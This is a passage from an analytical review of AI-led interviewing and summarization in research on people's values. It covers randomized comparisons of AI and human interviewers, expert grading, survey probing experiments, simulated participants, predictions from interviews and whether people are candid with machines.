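The study makes a good case that models neglect unusual opinions, but whether this is a fault depends on the opinion. A summary of 1,000 answers has to leave things out, and a policymaker doesn't need the remark about kombucha. An unusual argument against a tariff might be more useful than the fiftieth repetition of a common one, but the scores don't distinguish between these cases. The study also compared models only with one another, so it can't show whether a human analyst would have neglected fewer people.

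Models can also give different results when they read the same answers again. Turan and McKenzie found that they got clear topics most reliably by generating a list and then changing the instructions to merge or rename some of them. This is sensible, but they don't report how much the topics varied between runs. Before claiming that "privacy" was a major theme, a researcher could run the program several times and check that the theme keeps appearing.

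### Following a claim back to its source

The main safeguard in these tools is that each claim links to the words it is based on. The AI Objectives Institute says on its website that this "minimizes the hallucination problem". *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) presents VoicesView, a tool for following city council meetings that extends this approach. Each citation in its summaries opens the full text of a public comment and the meeting video at the moment the person made it.

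Links like these are very useful for catching false claims. A reader who followed the links from the Taiwanese claim about caregivers would soon see that the comments were about different things. Video helps even more, because it restores the speaker's tone of voice and what they said just before and after. But the quotations have to be long enough, and in the Mina trial they were often too short to show a member's reasoning. The links also help only if readers open them, and few will check hundreds.

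Citations are much less useful for finding omissions, because they start from what is already in the report. VoicesView retrieves ten comments on an issue before it writes a summary, so a reader could check every citation without learning that someone else had objected. In the Japanese consultation, dozens of citations supported the 13 findings, but there were more than 36,000 messages. But Team Mirai publishes the individual sessions anonymously, so a determined critic could look for what is missing.

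A better way to check for omissions is to list every comment that no claim cites and have a person read them. A researcher could do this because Talk to the City stores the source passages for each claim. In the invented example, the list would contain only Ella's comment. It wouldn't reveal that the report dropped Ben's condition, because the report still cites his comment. Reading a random sample would be a poor substitute, since a sample of 100 comments has only about a 10% chance of including a view that one person in 1,000 holds.

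The people who wrote the comments are best placed to notice that kind of loss. Turan and McKenzie recommend asking participants to confirm the model's summary of their views, which is practical in an online study if each person sees only their own claims. Researchers could also easily ask what is missing. If the Michigan participants had been asked that, the woman who repaired the abandoned house would probably have pointed out the omission.

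## Experiments that compare AI interviewers with human ones

Anthropic's two studies had no human interviewers. To find out whether a human would have learned more, researchers have to randomly assign people to an AI or human interviewer following the same guide and compare the transcripts. If people chose their interviewer, the two groups might differ from the start. In the largest experiment so far, for example, job applicants who chose an AI interviewer had lower test scores than those who chose a human.

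### Forty-one typed interviews

The study of academic help-seeking by Guven and colleagues is careful but small, with 20 AI-led and 21 human-led interviews in the analysis. Students sat on campus with their own devices and received questions by chat from either the small local model or one of the two non-expert interviewers in the next room. All the students knew whether their interviewer was a human or an AI.

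| Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Participant's text per interview (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Length of an answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| Time to produce a question (seconds) | 3 | 39 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

People gave the AI shorter answers than they gave human interviewers, but wrote 65% more in total because they answered more than twice as many questions. They gave the AI 31 answers of 112 characters and human interviewers 14 answers of 150, which come to about 3,500 and 2,100 characters, close to the measured totals. The difference in answer length could be due to chance, but the difference in total text is too large for that.

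The AI could ask so many questions because it produced them quickly. Human interviewers took 39 seconds per question, so their students spent about 9 minutes of an average 26.7-minute interview waiting. Students with the AI waited about a minute and a half out of 30.3 minutes. Excluding waiting time, students in both groups wrote at almost the same rate, about 112 characters per minute with a human interviewer and 113 with the AI. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that students wrote more per minute with the AI almost entirely because human interviewers took longer to read an answer and type the next question. A human who asked questions aloud would lose much less time.

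More text doesn't necessarily mean more depth, either. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) warns that an AI interviewer can keep people talking while asking hardly any questions that probe deeper and repeatedly breaking its instructions. The specificity scores are therefore more informative than the character counts.

### No detected difference in specificity

Answers to the human interviewers scored 0.2 points higher for specificity, a gap that could easily arise by chance in a group this small. But the result doesn't rule out a real difference between human and AI interviewers.

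Guven and colleagues estimate that the AI's scores were 0.16 points lower, with a confidence interval from 0.71 points lower to 0.36 points higher. (The interval is wider than a standard 95% interval because it allows for the nine comparisons they made.) The data therefore fit a moderate human advantage, a small AI advantage or no difference. The researchers say that a half-point gap remains possible and would matter. It would mean, for example, that half of the answers moved up one level, from "somewhat specific" to "mostly specific".

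The result for relevance is firmer because the interval excludes differences larger than about a tenth of a point. But nearly all answers got the top score, so the measure shows only that students in both groups stayed on topic.

Guven and colleagues discarded the AI-led interviews from the first day of the experiment, when the software was broken, but kept that day's four human-led ones. Those four had an average specificity of 3.21, compared with 3.88 for the human-led interviews on later days, so including them lowers the human average in the main result. Leaving out the broken software is reasonable if the aim is to test the repaired version, but it would then be fairer to leave out the humans' first day too. Guven and colleagues report this version as a check, with an interval from 0.94 points in favor of the humans to 0.21 in favor of the AI, so a human advantage of almost a full point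 is possible.

The scoring method may have put the AI at a disadvantage. The two coders scored each answer on its own. A student's story gets a high score if it is told in one long answer, but may get five middling scores if it is spread over five short ones. Since the AI asked more questions and got shorter answers, its transcripts could contain as much detail as the human interviewers' and still score lower. Scoring whole interviews would avoid this problem. The coders also gave identical specificity scores only 53% of the time, although they were within a point of each other in 94% of cases. This disagreement adds noise and makes any real difference harder to detect.

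The AI's clearest disadvantage was that students skipped its questions. Both groups had a skip button, but only five students used it, 22 times in all, and all five were interviewed by the AI. If the interviewer made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Guven and colleagues can't tell whether skipping felt less rude with a machine or whether the students had tired of its follow-up questions.

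### An earlier comparison in a seminar

In a 2024 study, Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned students to AI or human interviewers and claimed to be the first to compare the two in detail. Guven and colleagues call their own experiment the first direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, which they cite and from which they take their approach to scoring specificity. Their claim would be easier to defend if they had limited it to typed interviews or to samples large enough for statistical tests, since the earlier study had only six human-led and five AI-led interviews.

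The earlier study took place in a seminar on survey methods, held over Zoom. After a ten-minute lesson on interviewing, students interviewed each other about politics and democracy and took turns being interviewed by GPT-4 Turbo. Research assistants then checked whether everything the interviewers said followed the guidelines they had received. They counted an average of 72 violations per AI-led interview and 64 per human-led one.

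The totals were similar, but the kinds of mistakes differed. The human interviewers were responsible for 94% of the cases in which an interviewer broke the rule to restate answers to check their understanding, and for 75% of those in which an interviewer suggested an answer. The AI was responsible for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, and for 67% of the cases in which an interviewer judged what the person had said. Its judgments were usually compliments, such as calling a student's definition of politics "quite insightful".

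Counting violations gives all of these mistakes equal weight, but in a study of values, suggesting an answer to participants probably does more harm than complimenting them.

The missing follow-ups don't seem to be a fixed weakness of AI interviewers. The same model had followed up well in internal tests, and Wuttke and colleagues suspect that small changes to its instructions caused the problem. In Guven and colleagues' experiment, the AI often probed as many times as it was allowed to. How much an AI probes depends heavily on its instructions, so a comparison with humans always tests those instructions as well as the model.

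In the seminar, unlike in the later experiment, people gave longer answers to the AI than to the human interviewers, averaging 52 words compared with 33. Being able to speak to the AI probably explains much of this difference. The human-led interviews were spoken, while people could type or speak to the AI. Those who typed averaged about 21 words per answer. Apparently only one person managed to speak throughout, because of technical problems, and that person averaged about 63. Whether people spoke or typed may therefore have mattered more than who asked the questions.

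The human interviewers again got more specific answers, scoring 3.6 to the AI's 3.1, but there were only 11 interviews. Even together with the later result, this is only weak evidence that human interviewers get more specific answers in general. The students were equally satisfied with both kinds of interview, but they found the AI less interesting (2.5 compared with 3.9) and were less willing to repeat the AI interview. The faulty audio may explain this. People may also judge an AI interviewer more critically when they can compare it with a person, which Anthropic's participants couldn't do.

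### A field experiment with job applicants

By far the largest experiment is about hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomized 67,056 applications. An AI voice agent handled 40,103, human recruiters handled 13,557, and the remaining 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

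The AI telephoned applicants, told them it was an AI and followed the recruiters' interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics. Human recruiters also interviewed applicants by telephone, or in person if they came to an office. All applicants who completed the interview then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter always decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.7% received an offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human. A larger share of the AI group also started the job (6.6% compared with 5.6%) and was still employed a month later (5.4% compared with 4.6%). In a survey, 61% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the workers hired from the AI group were no less productive.

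In the 2025 paper, among everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started work, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. The AI group had more offers and more people who started work, but among those who started, about 82% were still employed after a month in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's own business school, instead applies the 6% only to people who accepted an offer and started work.

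Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI collected more relevant information. Its interviews covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for the human recruiters, and it got applicants to talk in ways that predicted a job offer in human-led interviews. Part of the difference in topics arose because the recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early when the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI ended only about 7% of its interviews that way. Stopping early in such cases can be efficient, so covering fewer topics doesn't always make an interview worse. The AI completed 42% of its interviews from opening to closing, only slightly more than the recruiters' 39%.

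The recruiters also knew who had conducted each interview. They scored interviews they had conducted themselves, but they only reviewed the AI interviews afterward. They rated the AI interviews more highly, mostly by giving medium scores instead of low ones, so more lenient scoring could explain some of the extra offers. If so, the leniency did little harm, because the people hired after AI interviews stayed and performed about as well as the others.

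About 5% of the AI-led interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% failed for technical reasons. Recruiters also took roughly twice as long to review an AI-led interview as a human-led one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI interviewer, but the AI may have influenced some of them, because it called anyone who hadn't decided in time, explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. Only 14% of the applicants invited to take a survey completed it. Among them, those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural but reported gender discrimination less often (3.3% compared with 6.0%). Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended, but he and Henkel had registered the study in advance and its main outcomes come from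 employment records.

### From hiring to values

The experiment is good evidence that an AI can hold spoken interviews with tens of thousands of people and cover an interview guide more consistently than a large staff. Jabarian and Henkel used 131 recruiters to help evaluate applicants, and any group that size will include people who rush or skip questions. In a study of values, differences between interviewers can look like differences between participants. For example, if each country had its own interviewers, one country might seem more worried about AI only because its interviewers probed more. Using a single AI interviewer would reduce this problem if it worked equally well in every language.

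The findings about information are much harder to transfer to studies of values. Job applicants have a reason to give full answers and make a good impression, whereas a person answering questions about how AI should behave gains nothing by elaborating. Recruiters also need many plain facts, such as whether someone can work nights, so covering more topics helps. In a study of values, an interviewer might do better to drop two topics and pursue one surprising answer.

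Employers can also check the results of a hiring interview by seeing whether the new worker turns up and stays, but research on values has no similar check. If someone says that an AI should respect people's choices, even harmful ones, no later event will show whether the interviewer understood them correctly. Jabarian cautions in the Chicago Booth article that voice AI currently suits structured, high-volume roles best. Exploratory conversations about values are much less structured.

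Applicants also knew that a human recruiter would review the conversation in either case, so the experiment can't show whether people speak more freely when no human will review what they say.

### Comparisons without random assignment

Liu and Yu (2025), in *MimiTalk*, compared 121 interviews by their own AI system with 1,271 media interviews. The AI's interviews scored higher for "information richness", a measure of how varied and unpredictable the wording was. Liu and Yu used statistical matching to make the two sets more alike, but matching can't change the fact that media interviewees talk for an audience while research participants talk to a researcher. Varied wording is also a doubtful sign of depth, because someone who rambles across many subjects would score well.

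Their smaller study is more useful. Ten researchers from different fields did both human and AI interviews with the same outlines, and the analysis was blind to which kind of interview each transcript came from. The AI interviews did well on technical matters, and the human ones captured more of people's cultural background and emotions. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but if the pattern holds, it counts against using AI interviews to study values, because people often explain their values through family, religion or something painful that happened to them.

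A comparison in Quirk's, a magazine for market researchers, had similar results. Participants were less engaged and more visibly irritated with the AI, and the human interviewers reached a deeper understanding because they adapted to each person. Researchers who read only transcripts can easily miss irritation, because an annoyed participant may give the same answers as one who is just brief.

### Experts, speech and newer models

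None of the randomized experiments included expert research interviewers, since even the professional recruiters specialized in hiring. The Copenhagen experiment also had only two human interviewers. If one was unusually good or bad at typing sympathetic follow-ups, that could skew the comparison, and interviewing 400 students wouldn't correct it.

The number of participants is easier to fix. If specificity scores varied as much as they did in the Copenhagen experiment, and AI and human interviewers were equally good, about 80 interviews in each group would give researchers a good chance of ruling out, with a 95% confidence interval, a human advantage of more than a quarter of a point. A university department could run a study of that size, ideally with eight or ten interviewers instead of two.

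Typing is a bigger problem because it probably puts human interviewers at more of a disadvantage than AI ones. The fairest test would have both interviewers speak, and only the hiring experiment came close to this.

The AI interviewers are also out of date. The Copenhagen experiment used a model built on a small one from 2023, and the seminar used an April 2024 version of GPT-4. Models from late 2026 are far more capable and would probably make fewer of the recorded mistakes, such as repeating questions or ignoring an unclear answer. It is less clear that they would be better at choosing which remark to pursue. Since both the AIs and the humans performed below their potential, it is hard to say which would do better in a fairer experiment.

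More recent studies often don't compare AI interviewers with human ones. In their larger 2026 study, Wuttke and colleagues compared their AI with a conventional survey. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) repeated three published interview studies, including one on Asian American identity and politics, with five AI interviewers. Its 450 participants, 30 for each interviewer and topic, could answer aloud. The study compared the AI interviewers only with one another, which can show which one interviews best but not whether it does as well as a person.

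One planned experiment would fill several of these gaps. A presentation on the World Bank website describes a randomized comparison of human callers and an AI voice agent, in which 800 people would answer questions about their confidence in vaccines. Outside reviewers at Harvard would rate transcripts without knowing whether a human or an AI asked the questions. The researchers also plan to compare the answers question by question, which would show whether people express more or less confidence in vaccines to an AI than to a human.

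## Comparisons with questionnaires, expert ratings and later answers

The World Bank's reviewers will be able to compare the AI's transcripts with human-led ones. Most researchers who study AI interviewers have no human-led transcripts, because human interviewers are expensive. They have instead judged AI interviewers by the opinions of expert readers, answers to a plain questionnaire, the performance of rival AI interviewers, and what interviewees later say or do.

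### Sociologists as judges

In August 2024, Geiecke and Jaravel recruited people on Prolific for 20 typed interviews with their AI interviewer. The interviews covered what makes life meaningful (five interviews), choosing a career (four), climate change (three), and the cost of living, housing, voting and trust in government (two each). Two sociology doctoral students independently graded each transcript. The graders came from Harvard and the London School of Economics (LSE), and all specialized in qualitative interviewing. They compared the AI's performance with what a human expert could have achieved with the same person in an online text chat, using a scale from 1 (as good as the worst human expert) through 3 (the average expert) to 5 (the best expert).

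The 40 grades averaged 2.95, with one 1, 13 each of 2, 3 and 4, and no 5s. Geiecke and Jaravel conclude that the AI was comparable to an average expert working under the same constraints but never matched the best.

Graders in this comparison judged the AI against an expert interviewer they imagined. Geiecke and Jaravel chose this design because results from a few real interviewers would depend on which interviewers were used. That is a fair point, but different graders can imagine different experts. The two grades for each transcript correlated at only 0.41, or 0.62 without one outlier. The graders also knew they were judging an AI, because they were told so in the question.

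"The same constraints" is a major qualification, because a human expert who has to type may do much worse than usual. Geiecke and Jaravel say that the grades do not provide a comparison with a full in-person interview.

A second exercise, in June and July 2025, helps show how much the format matters. Four doctoral students or recent graduates interviewed people at an LSE laboratory, face to face or by text chat, and an AI interviewed others by text or voice. Eight sociology doctoral students graded the transcripts without knowing which type of interview each came from. They gave each transcript two grades, one relative to an expert in a half-hour text chat and one relative to an expert in a half-hour face-to-face interview.

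| Interview | Average grade, text-chat benchmark | Average grade, face-to-face benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Human interviewers scored 1.3 points lower when they typed, which is the largest gap in the right-hand column and more than three times the standard error of the difference. This gap supports the suspicion that typing handicapped the human interviewers in earlier experiments. It also makes the AI's 2.95 less impressive, because that grade came from the format in which humans did worst. The AI's lead over human interviewers in text chat could easily be chance, as could either of the small gaps between its voice interviews and the face-to-face ones, because each row has only about 16 grades.

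The graders read transcripts even for spoken interviews, so a warm voice or a well-timed silence affected their grades only if it changed what the participant said. That is reasonable if the aim is to gather information, but the graders could not know what participants chose to withhold.

### Open text boxes and follow-up questions

Geiecke and Jaravel compared AI interviews with open text boxes, which a survey designer can add to a questionnaire without paying for interviewers. For their study of meaning in life, an AI interviewed 466 people in a sample that matched the US population on several characteristics, while a randomly chosen group answered in text boxes instead. The people who talked to the AI wrote 142% more words, were more confident in their answers and said they preferred the interview to text boxes. Sociologists judged that the interviews gave a deeper understanding of people's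 views.

The interviews also brought up topics that a researcher might have left off a list of options. For example, people mentioned caring for pets as a major source of meaning about as often as they mentioned religion and spirituality. But people could also mention pets in an open text box, so this finding is stronger evidence against fixed lists than against text boxes. An AI interviewer is also likely to get more words than a text box simply because it keeps asking questions.

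Comparing an AI's follow-ups with fixed ones, such as "Can you give an example?", is a harder test, since a survey can include fixed follow-ups without a language model. Cuevas and colleagues made this comparison in 2025. According to Geiecke and Jaravel's summary, participants were more satisfied with the AI interviewer, but their answers were no richer on several measures. Geiecke and Jaravel reply that their own AI interviewer produced transcripts that sociologists found rich. But those sociologists compared the interviews with text boxes and with how they imagined an expert would do, so their judgments don't show whether AI follow-ups work better than fixed ones. Much of the benefit of an AI interviewer could come from asking any follow-up question, even a fixed one.

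*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey experiment. In July 2024, the researchers, who work at NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to three versions of a short chat survey. The first group got no follow-ups. In the second, a chatbot could ask people to elaborate or to make an answer more relevant. In the third, it sorted answers into categories and asked people to confirm its choice. The chatbot could ask at most one follow-up per question. The questions covered the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, where people got their news, and their occupation.

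Barari and colleagues could compare open answers with and without probing only for the questions about the problem and the economy, because the group without follow-ups chose their news source and occupation from lists. Human coders who didn't know which group an answer came from found that probing made answers to these two opinion questions considerably more specific and more likely to include an explanation. Probing didn't make them more complete or relevant, though nearly all were relevant to begin with.

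The researchers also measured how unusual each answer's words were compared with everyone else's. For each word *w*, they compared its share of the person's answer, *p*(*w*), with its share of all answers to the question, *q*(*w*), and added up the results:

KL = Σ *p*(*w*) · log(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

If "groceries" makes up 10% of one answer but 1% of all answers, it adds about 0.23 to the total (using natural logarithms). A word that is equally common in both adds nothing. Answers to the probes scored no higher on this measure than first answers, and sometimes lower. People apparently gave more detail about topics that were already common. This is a smaller gain than a new idea, but it is still useful in a study of values, where the researcher may need to know the reason behind a common opinion.

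Barari and colleagues say the chatbot generally recognized when an answer needed elaboration. This is hard to accept, since it sent a follow-up to at least 96% of people on every question and so hardly distinguished between answers. Like a fixed list of follow-ups, probing almost everyone uses up people's patience on answers that were already good.

Requests for elaboration lengthened the average survey from three minutes to six. In the group without follow-ups, 43 people dropped out (about 7% of those who started), compared with 88 (about 13%) in one of the two chatbot groups. The paper's labels for the chatbot groups are inconsistent, so it is unclear which group this was. In the question-by-question analysis, only requests for elaboration raised drop-out, by 2 or 3 percentage points at the first question and not afterward. People who finished that version rated it slightly worse for ease,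 frustration and satisfaction, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the most annoyed respondents had presumably already dropped out.

The chatbot ran on a model descended from GPT-3, which was already old in 2024. A current model would probably write better follow-up questions, though it is less clear that people would be more willing to answer them.

### Asking people to confirm

People may accept a chatbot's categories for their answers even when human coders would not. In the group that was asked to confirm the chatbot's categories, people accepted 96% of those it proposed for their reasons for feeling good or bad about the economy, but human coders who checked a sample agreed with only 67%. For news sources, the figures were 93% and 61%.

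Coder error may explain some of this gap, because participants know what they meant and coders have to guess. But coders found no suitable category for 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question, while fewer than 5% of participants chose "none of the above". Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. Someone who has typed a quick answer has little reason to reject a plausible label.

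This weakens two kinds of evidence that studies of AI interviewers often rely on. One is participants' review of a machine's summary of their views. In the Michigan trial of Talk to the City, participants flagged 4.9% of the claims, but the true share of faulty claims may have been higher. The other is the rating at the end of an interview. Almost 97% of the professionals in Anthropic's study gave a high score for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts, and Geiecke and Jaravel use a similar question to measure quality. People may give high ratings as readily as they accept a label.

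Barari and colleagues suggest showing the chatbot's category as one option in a list instead of asking people to confirm it with a yes or no. For longer summaries, a researcher could show each person their own summary and that of someone with similar views, then ask which fits better. Someone who only wants to be agreeable would then pick their own summary no more often than chance.

### Five AI interviewers on the same topics

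The choice of AI interviewer also affects the results. *InterviewPlayground* compared five AI interviewers in interviews about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI in office work. All five ran on the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the differences came from their instructions and the software around the model.

LLMRoleplay covered the most of its interview guide and collected the most relevant material. It asked a specific question about every subtopic, probed when an answer lacked detail and clearly announced when it was moving on. InterviewGPT, from Wuttke and colleagues, tended to repeat a question when it didn't get a sufficient answer. One participant protested that this was "the sixth time you've asked me the same question". Repetition was the most common problem in the interviews that people rated worst. Guven and colleagues' first-day interviews,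 which used a much older model, also had this problem, so using a newer model doesn't fix it by itself.

The 15 studies were mainly meant to test whether simulated participants could have predicted the results. If they could, researchers could test an interviewer on simulated participants before using it with real people. Each simulated participant has a short description and 200 invented memories, six of them about the topic. When the interviewer asks a question, the program retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model writes the reply. The reply's style depends on six traits, including how talkative the simulated participant is and how willing they are to share private matters.

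The researchers ran the same five interviewers on 30 simulated people per topic and correlated the average scores with those from the human studies. The average correlation over 12 measures was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was much higher for some measures than for others.

| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
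| Encouraging remarks by the interviewer | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Leading questions | 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Share of the guide covered | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Amount of relevant material collected | 0.74 | 0.37 to 0.91 |
| Participants' overall experience | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.88 |
| Participants' comfort | 0.60 | 0.13 to 0.85 |

The correlations are highest for the interviewer's behavior, because the same software interviewed both real and simulated participants. A program that often uses a phrase such as "Thank you for sharing that" will use it with both. The correlations are lower for results that depend more on the participant, and lowest for how participants felt. Even these lower figures are uncertain. When other language models played the participants, the correlation for comfort ranged from 0.37 to 0.96, and the highest value came from one of the smallest models, which suggests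 that chance has a large influence with only 15 pairs of studies.

The team also matched the mix of traits in the simulated groups to what the human participants reported about themselves. They disclose this adjustment and had finalized the rest of the design beforehand, but a researcher starting a new study would not have those reports. Two team members work for Listen Labs, the AI-led interview company through which the project recruited its participants.

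Simulated people who disliked a question said so directly, and the interviewer moved on. Real people were less likely to tell the interviewer. Some reported the question with a button, which instructed the interviewer to change course, and some left a note in the questionnaire afterward, too late for the interviewer to respond. A developer who tested only on simulated people could wrongly conclude that the interviewer can tell from people's answers when to stop.

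Simulated people can also be too helpful. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 people tried a tool for rehearsing interviews, and nine worried that it made interviewing unrealistically easy. One participant, who was preparing a study of how users react when AI agents misbehave, found that the simulated answers covered everything she wanted to hear and left her little reason to follow up, whereas real answers come out "bit by bit". The *InterviewPlayground* team tried to prevent this by instructing its simulated people to mention one or two things and stop. Three experts rated the resulting excerpts about as realistic as real ones. Simulation therefore looks useful for catching an AI interviewer that repeats itself, but much less useful for learning how people will react to questions about painful subjects.

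### Predicting what people will say

LLMRoleplay comes from a project that tested whether an interview captures enough about a person's attitudes to predict their survey answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer held two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults, following the American Voices Project's interview guide. The same people took a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played several economic games. The researchers then gave a language model one person's interview at a time and had it predict that person's survey answers.

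People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, which limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. To measure this, participants did the tasks again two weeks later. "Normalized accuracy" is the model's accuracy divided by the person's consistency. Suppose someone answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If the model matches 68 of the original answers, its normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

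The 85% figure made the study famous under its original title, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. It compares the model's accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so it doesn't mean that the model got 85 out of 100 answers right. In the latest version, the model matched 69.4% of answers when it had the interview, while people matched 79.5% of their own. Dividing the two averages gives about 87%. A model given only demographic facts about each person matched 60.4% of answers, which is 76% of the rate at which people matched their own. The interview thus closed a little under half of the gap between the demographics-only model's accuracy and people's own consistency.

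The ratio can also overstate the model's accuracy when people's answers change. If someone repeats only 50 of 100 answers and the model matches 45, its normalized accuracy is 90%, although it got 55 answers wrong.

The model did just as well with a questionnaire as with the two-hour interview. Given people's other survey answers instead of the interview, it matched 69.3% of their answers. This comparison somewhat favors the questionnaire, which included other questions from the General Social Survey, and that makes the interview's equal performance more impressive. With both sources, the model reached 72.8%, which suggests that each contained useful information the other lacked. The study had no human-led interviews, so it can't show whether a human interviewer would have collected more useful material.

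Park and colleagues later trained a model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, and it reached 75.2%. They also compared simulated groups with real ones and identified eight distortions. For example, simulated people are too alike, and their opinions fit a single political dimension too closely. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys had about half the typical distortion of those based on demographic facts alone. *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research* (2025) replaces the life-story interview with questions based on theories of personality.

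Neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of what people did in games with real rewards, where the simulated players remained too rational. Chopra and Haaland's interviews about the stock market are more encouraging. Geiecke and Jaravel report that what people said in those interviews predicted their choices in a follow-up survey eight months later. Both the interviews and the later choices concerned investing, so the finding may not extend to other subjects.

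### Predictions and considered values

In *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), Park explains that participants' answers "basically become our ground truth". This standard makes sense for a study of prediction but is awkward for judging interviews about values, because people were interviewed on the grounds that survey answers leave out too much.

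Wuttke and colleagues describe three imaginary opponents of immigration who give the same survey answer for different reasons. A model that predicts all three answers gets a perfect score, even if it has no information about their circumstances, such as an apartment hunt, colleagues they like or their family's opinions. *What People Almost Did* (2026) rightly argues that matching behavior is enough if a simulation is used only to predict, but that a claim about people's reasons needs evidence about those reasons. For example, a correct count of posts can show that teens post less, but not that they hold back because of risk rather than disinterest.

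A model can also predict people's answers correctly for reasons that have little to do with how they think. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) calls this problem "alienness" and lists it among the field's main challenges. In a two-hour life story, people mention jobs, neighborhoods and churches, and a model trained on a lot of text about Americans could guess many of their opinions from those details alone. Researchers could check for this by deleting every passage in which people explain their views and running the predictions again. If accuracy barely fell, the original predictions would be little evidence of how well the interviewer had drawn out people's reasons.

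Considered values are those a person would still hold after thinking them through, and giving consistent answers over two weeks is weak evidence that someone holds such values. A woman who repeats her family's views on immigration may answer consistently and be very easy to predict. An interview that made her think might leave her less sure, and if her next survey answer then differed from the predicted one, it would count as a failed prediction.

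*What People Almost Did* recommends recording the situation, the person's reasoning and the action together, and checking the reasoning with participants or experts. In a study of what people want from AI, researchers could present a new case a few weeks later. The participant who wanted a chatbot to warn her father about halving his blood pressure tablets might get a case about a friend who wants to stop taking antidepressants. She would decide what the chatbot should do and explain why before seeing what the researchers had inferred from her interview. They could then compare her decision and her reason with their account of her values.

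## Whether people are candid with an AI interviewer

Predicting people's later questionnaire answers from an interview can't show whether they were candid, because someone may give the same flattering answer both times. There are plausible reasons to expect either more or less candor with an AI interviewer than with a human one.

People may be more candid with a machine because it doesn't judge them. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which covers people who use chatbots for mental health support, one participant said, "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot". The same participant felt judged by other people even while believing that those people weren't judging. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study of a sexual health chatbot, some interviewees expected embarrassing questions about sex to be easier to answer if a machine asked them.

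People may be less candid with an AI interviewer because it offers no relationship. A good human interviewer gets people to confide by building rapport, and people may make less effort for a program. They may also hold back because the program's owner keeps the transcript. But they could be more candid with a machine about some subjects and less about others. A man might find it easier to tell a machine that he drinks too much, but see no point in telling it about his father's death.

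### Automated surveys before language models

Survey researchers began removing the human interviewer decades ago, first with paper forms and then with computers and recorded telephone voices. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reviews this work. A 1996 meta-analysis by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler found that people disclosed more on computers than in traditional assessments, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatized behavior. In other studies, people reported more drug use and more sexual partners when they filled in a questionnaire themselves than when they answered an interviewer.

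In one technique, the interviewer stays in the room while the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People then answer more honestly, although they know someone will read the sheet later. This suggests that an interviewer's immediate judgment inhibits people more than a later reader's.

Survey mode also affects the attitudes people report. ICMA's *social desirability bias and mode effect* summarizes a Pew Research Center comparison in which satisfaction with family life was 18 percentage points higher by telephone than on the web. Telephone respondents were also 14 points more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. Researchers often treat the less flattering answer as the true one. That is sensible for drug use, since few people falsely confess to it, but it doesn't help determine how much discrimination a respondent really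 sees.

For *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau asked recent graduates about good and bad parts of their academic past and checked the answers against university records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a human caller, an automated telephone system or a web form. Web respondents reported more sensitive information than those who spoke to a human, and their answers were more accurate. Results for the automated telephone system fell in between.

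The records also let researchers separate differences in who takes part from differences in what people say, which most comparisons of this kind can't do. If graduates with poor grades hang up on human callers but fill in web forms, the web group will report more poor grades even if everyone who answers is honest.

This is good evidence for the first prediction. But an AI interviewer, unlike a web form or a recorded voice, responds to what people say, which could bring back some of the social pressure. According to Tirumala and colleagues, a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers.

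### An interviewer with or without an audience

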